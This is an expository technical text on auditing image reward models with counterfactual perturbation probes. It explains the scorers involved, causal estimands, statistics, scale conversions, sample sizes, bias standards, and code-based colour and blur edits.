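# Counterfactual Perturbation Probing of Image Reward Models

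## Image reward models and the idea of a counterfactual probe

An image reward model is a machine-learning model that takes in a picture, usually with the prompt used to generate it, and returns a score meant to reflect the picture's quality or how well people would like it. Developers use these scores to rank, filter and train text-to-image generators. A counterfactual probe tests what affects the score. The tester changes one property of the input, such as the colour of the light or the apparent gender of the person in the picture, keeps everything else the same, and measures how the score changes.

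### What a scorer returns and where its numbers go

An image generator makes pictures from a written description called a prompt. Most current generators start with random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the prompt, until a picture remains. Different starting noise leads to a different picture, so one prompt can yield any number of pictures, which vary a good deal in quality.

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward model as a function r(x, p) that assigns a single number, the score, to an image x and a prompt p. A scorer, in the broad sense, is any model that returns such a score, whether or not it was trained on people's choices between images. A human preference model is a scorer trained on such choices.

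Image reward models score images on different scales. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) gives scores for two generated faces from four reward models: 0.79 and 0.51 from ImageReward, 20.52 and 20.03 from PickScore, 0.30 and 0.26 from HPSv2.1, and 9.23 and 7.55 from MPS. The first face scores higher on all four, but whether its lead of 1.68 on MPS is larger than its lead of 0.04 on HPSv2.1 depends on how widely each model's scores usually spread. Audits therefore standardise scores before comparing reward models.

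One way developers use scores is to rank finished generators. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) averaged their scorer's scores for 1,000 pictures from each of six generators, and the averages ranked the generators in the same order as human judges did. Averages from CLIP, an older scorer, had a rank correlation of only 0.60 with the human ranking, though six generators is a small sample for a correlation.

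Developers also use scores to choose which pictures a generator learns from. The non-profit LAION ran its own scorer, the LAION aesthetic predictor, over billions of captioned web images and published the better-rated ones as a dataset. Stability AI then trained the earliest versions of its generator Stable Diffusion on that dataset, as Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*. One scorer can also filter the training data for another. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) gathered photographs for the training set of a new human preference model and kept only the 57,759 that an aesthetic predictor placed in the top tenth of their category. Any bias in that predictor could therefore have passed into the new model.

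At inference time, a scorer can pick the best of N candidate images for a prompt. In *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), human raters preferred PickScore's choice to an aesthetic predictor's 85.1% of the time. The gain depends heavily on the task. In *Getting Space Right* (2026), selection by CLIP, ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2 or HPSv3 raised a generator's overall score on a mainly spatial test by less than 0.6 points from 70.76, while the researchers' purpose-built selector raised it by 3.7 points.

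The score can also be the goal of training itself. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, write the usual objective as

maximise E[r(x, p)] − β · KL(new generator ‖ original generator),

where E is the average over prompts and generated pictures, KL measures how far the new generator's output has drifted from the original's, and β sets the price of drifting. Training can go further than selection. With a reward that a program could check automatically, Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, found that the best of 16 pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with a vision-language model (a language model that also takes in pictures) as the picker, came 9.3 points behind a single picture from the same generator after reinforcement learning. Some methods leave the generator alone and adjust its starting noise to raise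 the score. Whatever the route, a property that lifts the score tends to become more common in the pictures that come out, whether or not anybody wanted it.

### The scorers that recur

Most scorers derive from CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) trained both encoders on 400 million image-text pairs to produce similar vectors for an image and its accompanying text. *CLIPScore* (2021) turned that similarity into a score, originally for judging image captions. A CLIP score essentially measures how well an image matches a text, because CLIP was not trained to judge which of two images is better.

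*Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) proposes VQAScore, another measure of how well an image matches its prompt. The score is the probability that a question-answering model assigns to "Yes" when given the image and the question "Does this figure show …?", with the prompt filled in.

The LAION aesthetic predictor takes only the image as input and consists of a few linear layers on top of CLIP's image vector. LAION described its output as a prediction of how much people would say they like an image on a scale from 1 to 10, but this only loosely fits the training data. Taylor and colleagues traced about 60% of the 428,632 training images to a photography contest site, where members had voted on how good a picture was for a set theme, so votes from different themes were not on the same scale.

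The remaining scorers, ImageReward, PickScore, HPSv2, HPSv2.1, MPS and HPSv3, are human preference models. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) introduced HPSv2, and HPSv2.1 is a later release of the same model. *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced MPS. The backbone in the table is the pretrained network that supplies a scorer's features.

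| Scorer | Year | Backbone | Training data | Question put to annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2021 | its own two encoders | 400 million image–text pairs | none |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 2022 | CLIP, image side only | 428,632 rated images | How much do you like this image, from 1 to 10? (nominally) |
| ImageReward | 2023 | BLIP, another image–text model | 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts | Rate match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then rank the images |
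| PickScore | 2023 | CLIP-H, a large CLIP | 583,747 choices by users of a web app | Which of these two do you prefer, or is it a tie? |
| HPSv2 (later HPSv2.1) | 2023 | CLIP-H | 798,090 choices (figure for HPSv2) | Rank these images, all from one prompt |
| VQAScore | 2024 | CLIP-FlanT5, a CLIP image encoder joined to a language model | about 665,000 public question–answer examples | none about preference |
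| MPS | 2024 | CLIP with a layer that relates words to image regions | 918,315 pairs | Rate both images from 1 to 5 on aesthetics, detail, match with the prompt, and overall |
| HPSv3 | 2025 | Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model | 1.17 million comparisons | Which of these two is better, considering aesthetics, match with the prompt and coherence? |

"Human preference" therefore covers several different questions. Mannering and colleagues compared the instructions and found that PickScore's users had to click the image they "personally prefer", that the HPS annotators had to weigh personal aesthetic appeal along with quality and match, and that ImageReward's instructions put the least weight on personal taste. On a smaller point, sources disagree about HPSv3's backbone. Ma and colleagues name Qwen2-VL, while Su and colleagues and *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) name the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The correct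 backbone should be confirmed before HPSv3 is compared with its untuned base.

Several of these models are old for this field but still in daily use. ImageReward and PickScore were trained mainly on images from the versions of Stable Diffusion and its variants available in 2023. *CANDOR* (2026) evaluates a new training method with CLIPScore, the LAION aesthetic score, PickScore, HPSv2.1 and ImageReward, in categories it calls standard. *T-DIG* (2026) reports VQAScore and HPSv3 as well, and *Cosmos 3* (2026), which describes a large family of models, relies on HPSv3 and a CLIP-based aesthetic predictor. *Aligning One-Step Generative Models with Reward-Weighted Transport Distillation* (2026) still uses the original HPSv2 as a training reward. MPS is used less often, but Mannering and colleagues probed it alongside the others in 2026. As of January 2026, LAION had released no newer aesthetic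 model. HPSv3 has a proposed successor, *HPSv3++* (2026), whose score also depends on how capable the generator is and how far its reinforcement learning has progressed.

### The pairwise training rule

Human preference models learn from comparisons. An annotator looks at two images, A and B, for the same prompt p and picks one. The standard rule, which goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry, ties the choice to the scores:

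P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A, p) − r(B, p)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of half a point gives 0.62, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. Training adjusts the model to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log sigmoid(r(winner, p) − r(loser, p)). Each pair's effect on the scores is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model currently gives to the actual choice. The effect is therefore large when the model gives that choice a low probability and close to zero when it already orders the pair correctly by a wide margin.

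The published variants differ in detail. Kirstain and colleagues and Wu and colleagues write the rule as a softmax over two scores, e^a / (e^a + e^b), which is the same rule once the numerator and denominator are divided by e^a. PickScore's data counts a tie as half a win for each image. Xu and colleagues break a ranking of up to nine images into as many as 36 pairs. HPSv3 models each score as a normal distribution and averages the probability over both distributions, which reduces the effect of careless or disputed labels.

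Even a reward model that fits human preferences well leaves much about them unexplained. On users' held-out choices, with half credit where a tie was involved, PickScore reached 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for human annotators who guessed at the same choices and 56.8% for chance.

Two features of the rule matter for probes. First, it depends only on score differences between images that share a prompt. Adding the same amount to every score under one prompt changes no probability, so the training gives scores no natural zero and no direct warrant for comparing them across prompts. Second, the label records which image won but not why. Su and colleagues point out that the two images in an ordinary preference pair often differ in style, artefacts and faithfulness to the prompt all at once. If winning images also tend to have warmer colours, a model can fit the data partly by scoring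 warm colours higher, and its accuracy on similar pairs will not reveal this.

### Comparing groups and changing one factor

The obvious test for such a habit, comparing the average scores of pictures with and without the property, can be badly misleading, even about the direction of an effect.

Suppose a scorer gives every portrait 5.0, adds 0.6 if the picture is sharp, and subtracts 0.1 if the sitter belongs to group A. A tester collects 100 portraits of group A, of which 80 are sharp, and 100 of group B, of which 40 are sharp. The average score is 5.0 + 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 5.38 for group A and 5.0 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 5.24 for group B. Group A leads by 0.14 because its larger share of sharp portraits adds 0.24 to the gap, while the penalty for group A removes only 0.10. The tester can't separate these two effects using the averages alone, and wrongly concludes that the scorer favours group A.

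Taylor and colleagues provide a real comparison of this kind. They split LAION's dataset at an aesthetic score of 6.5, a common threshold for high quality, and found that captions mentioning women appear above the threshold more often than expected by chance, and captions mentioning men less often. This is the right comparison for studying what the filter lets through, but it doesn't show whether the predictor responds to the sitter's gender, because the images above the threshold differ in other ways too. For example, the 25 most common web domains above the threshold, including several where photographers and artists show their work, supply about 52% of the images there, while the 25 most common in the whole dataset supply about 36% of its images. Captions are also an unreliable record of what an image shows, because, as Taylor and colleagues note, people may not bother to write that a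 sitter is white.

One fix is to compare sharp portraits only with sharp ones, and blurred portraits only with blurred ones. This removes the effect of sharpness from the gap, but it only works because someone thought to measure sharpness. Lighting, pose, clothing and background would each need the same treatment, and any cause nobody listed would still contribute to the gap.

In a counterfactual probe, the tester takes one sharp portrait of a sitter from group B and changes only the group. The score in the example falls from 5.6 to 5.5. For a blurred portrait, it falls from 5.0 to 4.9. The difference is −0.1 each time, whatever the proportion of sharp pictures in the collection, and the tester doesn't need to know that sharpness affects the score. Each original portrait and its altered version form a counterfactual pair, and the property the tester intends to change is the target factor.

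A counterfactual probe depends on changing one attribute and nothing else. Abdel Magid and colleagues, who scored matched sets of faces that differ mainly in race or gender, acknowledge that the faces often also differ in earrings, facial hair or background. These unintended differences reintroduce the confounding that matching was supposed to remove.

### The parts of a probe

A counterfactual probe starts with base images. Mannering and colleagues used 100 portraits from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for 40 facial attributes. This choice limits the conclusion, since an effect on celebrity portraits may not hold for landscapes or crowds.

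Mannering and colleagues then perturbed the pictures, using an editing model to push each attribute up or down by four random amounts between −0.5 and 0.5, which made 16,000 edited pictures. The signed amount is the edit strength. Other target factors require different tools. A few lines of code can shift a colour exactly, while a probe of wording edits the prompt and leaves the picture as it is.

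The prompt has to be chosen as carefully as the picture. If it reads "a photo of a woman" and the edit turns the woman into a man, the score should fall because the picture no longer matches the prompt. Mannering and colleagues therefore scored every picture against "a photo of a face". They then repeated the analysis for the attractiveness edits with an empty prompt, prompts that named the edited attribute, and captions from a language model.

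*Counterfactual Perturbation Probing of Image Reward Models* tests seven scorers. Two of them, CLIP and the LAION predictor, were not trained on human preferences and serve as controls. Several of the human preference models started out as CLIP, so a pattern that appears in them but not in CLIP probably comes from the preference data.

The basic statistic is the score difference between an edited picture x′ and its original x, r(x′, p) − r(x, p). Its mean over many pairs estimates the average effect of the target factor. With graded edits, a tester can instead correlate the score with the edit strength, as Mannering and colleagues did. They found a correlation of 0.64 for PickScore on the attribute "attractive".

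The last part of the probe is a check on whether the quality of the editing affects the scores. An editing model may handle some attributes more cleanly than others because its training data contained more examples of them, and a scorer could then be responding to the cleaner editing. To address this, Mannering and colleagues also scored unedited photographs, mainly with HPSv3, which was trained on real photographs as well as generated pictures. Its scores still rose with attractiveness, at a correlation of 0.35. This check has no editing artefacts, but it compares existing pictures, so other differences between them may also affect the scores. An effect that appears in both designs is harder to attribute to the flaws of either.

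## Turning paired scores into a measure of bias

A probe produces one score difference for each counterfactual pair. Before reporting a bias, the tester has to decide which average these differences are meant to estimate and what difference an unbiased scorer would show.

### The average treatment effect

Let x(1) be a version of a picture that has the target factor, and x(0) a version that lacks it but is otherwise identical. The average treatment effect (ATE) is

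ATE = E[r(x(1), p) − r(x(0), p)],

where E is the average over a population of pictures and prompts. The term comes from medical and social statistics, where the treatment is a drug or a policy. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, applied it to reward models for text, and the definition works for images without any change.

A dataset normally holds only one of the two versions, and the tester has to make the other. Testers can therefore also average over only the pictures that started with the factor, which gives the average treatment effect on the treated (ATT), or only those that started without it, which gives the effect on the untreated (ATU). If a share q of the pictures started with the factor, then

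ATE = q · ATT + (1 − q) · ATU.

To estimate the ATT, the tester edits the factor out, so the original picture is x(1) and the effect is the original's score minus the edited picture's score, the reverse of the usual order.

The ATT and ATU are equal if the factor shifts every score by the same amount. They differ when the shift depends on something that is more common among pictures with the factor. Suppose a smile adds 0.5 to the score of a sharp portrait but only 0.1 to a blurred one, and that 80% of smiling portraits are sharp, compared with 40% of unsmiling ones. The ATT is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42, while the ATU is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26. If 30% of the portraits show a smile, the ATE is 0.31. The ATU is the most relevant to someone worried that training on the score will add smiles to pictures that had none. Reber and colleagues found that the averages can differ substantially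 in practice.

Simply comparing pictures with and without the factor gives the ATT plus a baseline gap, which is the difference the two groups would show if no picture had the factor. In the earlier portrait example, the ATT was −0.10 and the baseline gap was 0.24. Collecting more pictures doesn't shrink the baseline gap. Reber and colleagues tested several reward models for text and found that group comparisons gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than their estimates from rewritten text.

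The definition also assumes that both versions of a picture could exist. Reber and colleagues had trouble when a language model, asked to give a negative tone to a neutral question about folding clothes, wrote of clothes that were "annoyingly the same size". They used only datasets in which the factor made sense for every example. Similarly, a landscape has no smile to remove. For race, Abdel Magid and colleagues accept that true counterfactuals are not well defined, so an estimated effect of race is the effect of whatever the makers of the dataset changed.

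### The statistics in use

The mean paired difference is the most direct estimate of the ATE and is in the scorer's own units, but opposite effects cancel out when averaged. Abdel Magid and colleagues found that scores tended to favour male faces for male-dominated occupations and female faces for female-dominated ones. Averaging over all occupations would hide much of that pattern, so a tester should at least report the spread of the differences and break them down by prompt.

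Another option is to count wins. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (2025) defines the win rate of one image-generation method over another as the percentage of prompts on which its picture gets the higher score. In a probe, the win rate is the percentage of pairs in which the version with the factor scores higher than the version without it. The win rate has no units, so testers can compare it across scorers, but it ignores the size of each win. If the factor raises nine scores by 0.01 and lowers a tenth by 0.5, it wins 90% of the pairs although the mean difference is −0.041. The formula also counts ties as losses, so 40 wins, 20 ties and 40 losses give a win rate of 40%, which wrongly suggests a disadvantage. Counting each tie as half a win corrects the rate to 50%.

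Some datasets contain more than two versions of each picture. Abdel Magid and colleagues rank the versions within each matched set, giving 1 to the highest score, and average the ranks for each racial group. They point out that ranks reveal a consistent order even when the differences in score are small. However, a group can come first in every set by a margin too small to affect any decision. A group's rank also depends on which other groups are in the set.

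With graded edits, testers can correlate the score with the edit strength, as Mannering and colleagues did with 400 edited pictures per attribute. A correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, not how steep the line is. Suppose the score rises by one point per unit of edit strength, and the strengths are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. If the scores of the unedited faces have a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation is 0.82. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the correlation drops to 0.50, though the edit has the same effect. The correlations of 0.64 for PickScore and 0.30 for ImageReward on "attractive" therefore don't show how far either score moves. A score that rises and then falls as edit strength increases can also give a correlation near zero. Comparing attributes is difficult too, because an edit strength of 0.5 may change a face much more for one attribute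 than for another.

For two factors at once, Abdel Magid and colleagues use the regression

s = b0 + b1 · race + b2 · gender + b3 · (race × gender),

fitted separately for each scorer, dataset and prompt. To see what the coefficients mean, take two racial groups and code White as 0, Black as 1, men as 0 and women as 1. Suppose the average scores are 0.30 for White men, 0.10 for White women, 0.00 for Black men and −0.10 for Black women. Then b0 is 0.30, b1 is −0.30, b2 is −0.20 and b3 is 0.10. The coefficient b2 is the gap between women and men among White faces only. Among Black faces the gap is b2 + b3 = −0.10, and the average of the two gaps is −0.15. Abdel Magid and colleagues describe b2 as the overall difference between women and men. That is correct if they centred the codes around zero, but not if they used plain zeros and ones, so a reader needs to know the coding before interpreting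 the number.

Mannering and colleagues use a different regression, LASSO, to find which labelled attributes best predict HPSv3's scores for unedited photographs. LASSO penalises large coefficients, and it drops more attributes as the penalty grows. "Attractive" stayed in the model until the penalty reached 0.63, while the next attribute, "wearing hat", dropped out at 0.25. These numbers rank predictors and don't measure causal effects. When several attributes are correlated, LASSO tends to keep one and drop the rest, so dropping out early is weak evidence that an attribute has no effect.

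### Standardising, repeated tests and shared base images

Testers standardise scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so the standardised effect depends on how much scores vary across the dataset. If warm light adds 0.1 to every score, the standardised effect is 0.5 in a set of plain portraits with a standard deviation of 0.2, but only 0.2 in a set of busy scenes with a standard deviation of 0.5. Cohen's d, which Reber and colleagues report, has the same weakness because it also divides a mean difference by a standard deviation.

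Abdel Magid and colleagues standardised scores within each dataset and scorer. With occupation prompts, they found weaker demographic effects in SocialCounterfactuals, which shows people in occupational settings, than in CausalFace, which shows computer-generated faces. They suggest that uniforms and backgrounds partly suppress the influence of demographics on the score. That may be right, but more varied scores in SocialCounterfactuals would also shrink the standardised effects, even if the raw effects were the same in both datasets. Publishing the raw differences and standard deviations would show which explanation holds.

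When a factor has no effect, a test at p < 0.05 still comes out significant 5% of the time, so running many tests produces false positives. A hypothetical audit of five scorers on 300 prompts runs 1,500 tests and would produce about 75 false positives on average if the factor affected none of the scorers. Abdel Magid and colleagues use the p < 0.05 threshold to select coefficients, then look at the prompts with the largest effects. Selecting the largest estimates also exaggerates the size of the effects, because some of those estimates are large partly by chance.

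One remedy is the Holm method, which Mannering and colleagues used for a pair of tests in their study of human raters. With m tests, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. For hundreds of prompts, testers more often control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. Agreement across scorers can add some support, but less than it would if the scorers were independent, because several of them started from CLIP and may share its biases.

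Pictures edited from the same base are not independent observations. If a tester makes m edits of each base image, and any two score differences from the same base have correlation ρ, then n differences carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With 100 base faces, four edits each and a correlation of 0.5, the 400 differences are equivalent to about 160 independent ones. The simple fix is to average the differences for each base and treat the 100 averages as the data. Mannering and colleagues similarly averaged each participant's answers before statistical testing.

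Ignoring the shared base can also make a result look too uncertain. In a matched set, the background and pose affect every version's score in much the same way, so their effects largely cancel when the tester compares versions within the set. An ordinary regression that ignores the matching leaves this variation in the error term, which can hide a real effect. Adding a separate intercept for each matched set removes the shared variation from the error term.

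### From score gaps to preference probabilities

For a human preference model, the tester can use the choice rule from training to convert a score gap into the probability that a person would choose the higher-scored picture. The gap must be on the scale this rule uses.

Xu and colleagues trained ImageReward on the sigmoid of the unscaled score gap between two images. The released model shifts its output and divides it by about 1.03, so the tester has to multiply the gap between its scores by 1.03 before applying the sigmoid. PickScore needs no adjustment because Kirstain and colleagues use its score directly in the choice rule. They define that score as the similarity between the text and image vectors times a learned factor.

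HPSv2.1's scale is easier to get wrong because its released code returns the plain cosine similarity between the text and image vectors, which can't exceed 1, while training multiplies this similarity by a learned factor. This factor is usually close to 100 in CLIP-family models, so the table uses 100, but a tester should read the exact value from the model's files. The original *Human Preference Score* (2023) also multiplied its similarity by 100, but only to make the numbers easier to read.

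| Scorer | Published scores | Gap | Multiply by | Probability for the higher-scored face | Range left by rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 0.79 and 0.51 | 0.28 | 1.03 | 57.2% | 56.9–57.4% |
| PickScore | 20.52 and 20.03 | 0.49 | 1 | 62.0% | 61.8–62.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.30 and 0.26 | 0.04 | about 100 | 98.2% | 95.3–99.3% |

The smallest raw score gap gives by far the largest probability. A tester who forgot the factor of 100 would calculate 51% for HPSv2.1 and conclude that the model scored the faces almost equally.

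Rounding to two decimals hardly affects ImageReward or PickScore, but it matters for HPSv2.1. Each of its scores could be off by up to 0.005, so the true gap lies between 0.03 and 0.05. Multiplying that gap by 100 gives odds between 20:1 and 148:1 in favour of the higher-scored face. Auditors of this model should report its scores to at least four decimals.

These probabilities are predictions and may not match real choices. Wu and colleagues report in the *HPS v2* code repository that HPSv2.1 matches people's choices 84.1% of the time on its own test set and 74.8% of the time on pictures from newer generators. A 98% prediction can still be right for an easy pair, but a tester should check predictions this confident against human choices. The two faces are also not a counterfactual pair. Stable Diffusion 1.5 made the higher-scored face, and GPT-Image-2 made the other from a blurred copy of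 it, so the score gap includes differences in artefacts and sharpness as well as attractiveness.

The rule may also be less reliable for very similar pictures. Su and colleagues note that it assumes a choice depends only on each image's separate quality, not on any interaction between the two. But people comparing two nearly identical pictures may focus on the one visible difference, or may see no reason to choose. Kirstain and colleagues account for people who see no reason to choose by predicting a tie when the two probabilities differ by less than a threshold, which they tune on held-out choices. A probe can use the same threshold to check whether an edit is large enough to change the predicted choice.

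With many pairs, the tester should convert each gap to a probability before averaging, because the sigmoid is not a straight line. Gaps of 0 and 4 correspond to probabilities of 50% and 98%, which average 74%, whereas the average gap of 2 would give 88%. HPSv3 treats each score as a distribution, so it requires a different calculation. If each score has a standard deviation of 1, a lead of two points gives about 82% instead of 88%. CLIP and the LAION aesthetic predictor have no choice rule, so a tester can't convert their gaps this way.

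Even two releases of one model can have different scales. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark of 22 generators, average scores (multiplied by 100) range from 23.55 to 27.86 with version 2.0 and from 14.51 to 31.34 with version 2.1. According to the repository, users should not compare scores between the versions.

### How many pairs a probe needs

The number of pairs depends on the smallest effect worth detecting, δ, and on the standard deviation of the paired differences, σ. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size δ,

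n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ² ≈ 7.85 · σ² / δ².

In a hypothetical probe where σ is 0.20, the tester needs 126 pairs to detect a shift of 0.05, according to the formula. Detecting a shift half as large takes four times as many, or about 500. If the probe covers 300 prompts and the tester guards against false positives by dividing the 5% significance level by 300, each prompt needs about 340 pairs instead of 126 to detect the 0.05 shift.

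Pairing greatly reduces the number of pictures needed. Suppose the individual scores in the same hypothetical probe have a standard deviation of 0.50 because the base pictures vary widely. A comparison of two unrelated groups would then need about 1,570 pictures per group to detect the same shift, or 3,140 in total, compared with 252 for the paired design.

In these calculations, n is the number of base images, so ten edits of one photograph don't count as ten pairs. A larger sample reduces only random error. If the editing tool slightly sharpens every picture, adding pairs won't remove the effect of sharpening from the estimate.

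### When a sensitivity is a bias

The ATE measures how sensitive a score is to a factor. The tester needs a reference point to call that sensitivity a bias. Three are plausible: no change, the change the prompt calls for, and the change in human raters' scores.

The no-change standard suits factors that should be irrelevant to quality. Abdel Magid and colleagues use it for race and gender when the prompt mentions neither, so any ATE clearly different from zero counts as a bias. It is the easiest standard to apply because it needs no data beyond the scores.

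A standard of zero difference fails when the prompt asks for the factor, because the score should then change. The prompt usually determines only the direction of that change, though, and not its size. If the prompt is "a red car", turning the car blue should lower the score, but it is unclear whether by 0.1 or by 1. Mannering and colleagues combine the two standards by proposing that scores should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt explicitly asks for it.

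Human raters provide a standard for both the direction and the size of a model's preference. The tester shows people the same counterfactual pairs and compares their choices with the model's probabilities. Suppose people choose the warmer-coloured version 55% of the time, while the model's probability is 70% for every pair. These figures correspond to score gaps of 0.20 and 0.85, so the model responds to warm colour about four times as strongly as people do. This standard is close to what human preference models learn in training, and it separates the model's errors from habits it picked up from its annotators.

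Those habits can themselves be the problem. Suppose the prompt is "a photo of an unattractive face" and an edit makes the face more attractive. The score should stay the same under the no-change standard and fall under the prompt standard, but it might well rise under the human standard. In Mannering and colleagues' study, 47 people ranked faces, and they tended to give higher ranks to faces they found more attractive, even when the instructions asked about image fidelity. They saw no text prompt, so we can only infer that they would do the same with this one. If they did, a model that matched human choices perfectly would count as unbiased under the human standard even though it gave a higher score to the picture that ignores the prompt.

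The prompt standard matters most for a scorer that will train a generator, because a user who asks for an unattractive face should be able to get one. The human standard is more useful for finding out where a bias came from, but it depends on what raters are asked. In the same study, attractiveness was more strongly associated with rank when raters were asked for their aesthetic preference than when they were asked about fidelity (p = 0.028). A tester who collects human choices as a reference should therefore use the same instructions that the model's own annotators received. Otherwise, the comparison will mix a difference in wording with a fault in the model.

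## Perturbations computed by code: colour, light and overlaid text

Some probes need no generative model. A few lines of code can make a picture more colourful, darken it, blur it or print a word across it without moving any object. The tester knows exactly how each pixel changed and can repeat the edit on any picture at any strength. Off-target changes still occur, but they are fewer and easier to measure than with a generative editing tool.

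### Formulas for colour, light and sharpness

A digital picture usually stores three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. A common formula for the pixel's grey value is

g = 0.299 · red + 0.587 · green + 0.114 · blue,

where the weights roughly follow how bright each colour looks to people. To change the saturation, the tester mixes each of the pixel's three colour values, v, with its grey value:

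v′ = s · v + (1 − s) · g.

The picture turns grey at s = 0, stays the same at s = 1 and becomes more vivid above 1. For example, an orange-brown pixel (200, 100, 50) has a grey value of 124. At s = 1.5 it becomes (238, 88, 13), a stronger orange with the same grey value.

The table shows that the usual formulas for brightness and contrast are less selective. In the table, m is the mean grey value of the whole picture. *Lost in Read-out* (2026) defines brightness as mean luminance and contrast as the standard deviation of luminance. The table uses these definitions with grey value in place of luminance. Colourfulness is Hasler and Süsstrunk's measure, which combines the differences between the colour channels.

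| Edit | Formula | Brightness | Contrast | Colourfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | v′ = s · v + (1 − s) · g | unchanged | unchanged | × s |
| Brightness, by a factor | v′ = b · v | × b | × b | × b |
| Brightness, by a shift | v′ = v + d | + d | unchanged | unchanged |
| Contrast, all channels | v′ = m + c · (v − m) | unchanged | × c | × c |
| Contrast, grey values only | v′ = v + (c − 1) · (g − m) | unchanged | × c | unchanged |

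A tester who multiplies every value by 1.2 to measure the effect of brightness therefore also raises contrast and colourfulness by 20%. The shift and the grey-only contrast formula avoid this. The entries hold only while every value stays between 0 and 255, so it is worth measuring brightness, contrast and colourfulness before and after the edit.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. In Gaussian blur, the weights decrease with distance, and a width σ, in pixels, sets how quickly. Noise adds a random number to each pixel value, and the standard deviation of these numbers sets the strength. JPEG compression splits the picture into 8×8-pixel blocks, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern. A lower quality setting rounds more heavily, which removes fine detail and can leave visible block edges. *Benchmarking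 Large Multimodal Models against Common Corruptions* (2024) uses 29 such corruptions, including several kinds of blur and noise, from two public code libraries, so testers rarely have to write their own.

### Sweeping the strength

The score difference from a single edit may depend heavily on the edit's strength. A sweep applies the same edit at several strengths and averages the score differences at each strength over many base pictures, which gives a response curve. For multiplicative edits, the strengths should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so that halving and doubling the saturation count as equally large steps.

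Suppose a sweep of saturation gives these mean differences:

| s | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score difference | −0.30 | −0.12 | 0 | +0.08 | +0.03 |

The reward peaks near s = 1.41 and falls as saturation increases further. A straight line through the five points rises by 0.17 per doubling of saturation, which wrongly suggests that more colour always helps. Someone who tested only s = 2 would report a gain of 0.03 and conclude that saturation hardly matters.

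The average curve can also hide differences between individual pictures. If a dull photograph scores best at s = 1.6 and a vivid one at s = 0.9, the scorer may be giving its highest scores at one level of colourfulness. If so, plotting each score against the picture's measured colourfulness instead of s would show the two peaks in the same place.

*Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) provides a real example of a peak. It blended pictures x with random noise u, as λ · x + (1 − λ) · u, and scored the blends with CLIP. The scores rose as the noise increased, until λ fell to 0.45, where the picture makes up less than half of the blend. Someone testing only light noise would have concluded that noise raises the score.

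A score may plateau because further change to the picture really doesn't affect it, or because the edit has stopped changing the picture. Heavy corruption can also make the scorer's features lose information. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work by Bao and colleagues in which the vectors from CLIP encoders became more alike as corruption worsened. The scores would then be similar whatever the pictures showed.

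Scores can also change when an edit is too small to see. In *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang and Wan (2025) added 1 to every colour value below 255 in pictures that Stable Diffusion 3 generated from 1,000 prompts. Nobody could see the difference, but VQAScore changed by 0.44 points on average and by up to 10.36, on a scale from 0 to 100. CLIPScore changed by 0.74 on average and by up to 7.30. In the same experiments, the best and worst of four generators differed by only 0.63 in average CLIPScore.

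These are absolute changes, so increases and decreases don't cancel, and they are little help in judging whether a brighter picture scores higher. They do give a noise floor, the amount a single picture's score can move without a meaningful cause. A difference of one CLIPScore point on one photograph is weak evidence of such a cause, but the same average difference over several hundred photographs would be strong evidence.

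### What can still go wrong

Code edits can't change the sitter's face, clothes or pose, and they avoid the biases a generative model could introduce. They can still alter the content slightly, because colour and light carry meaning. Reducing green can make grass look like straw, and darkening an afternoon scene can make it look like dusk. Strong blur can remove a small object.

Clipping is the most common technical fault. At s = 2, the saturation formula turns the orange-brown pixel into (276, 76, −24). The file can only hold values from 0 to 255, so the software stores (255, 76, 0), which is slightly redder and has a grey value of 121 instead of 124. Vivid pictures clip at lower strengths than dull ones, so the same s makes a weaker and less clean edit in them. Clipping can therefore produce a plateau in the score curve that has nothing to do with the scorer. Testers should report the share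 of clipped values at each strength and ignore the part of the curve where that share is large.

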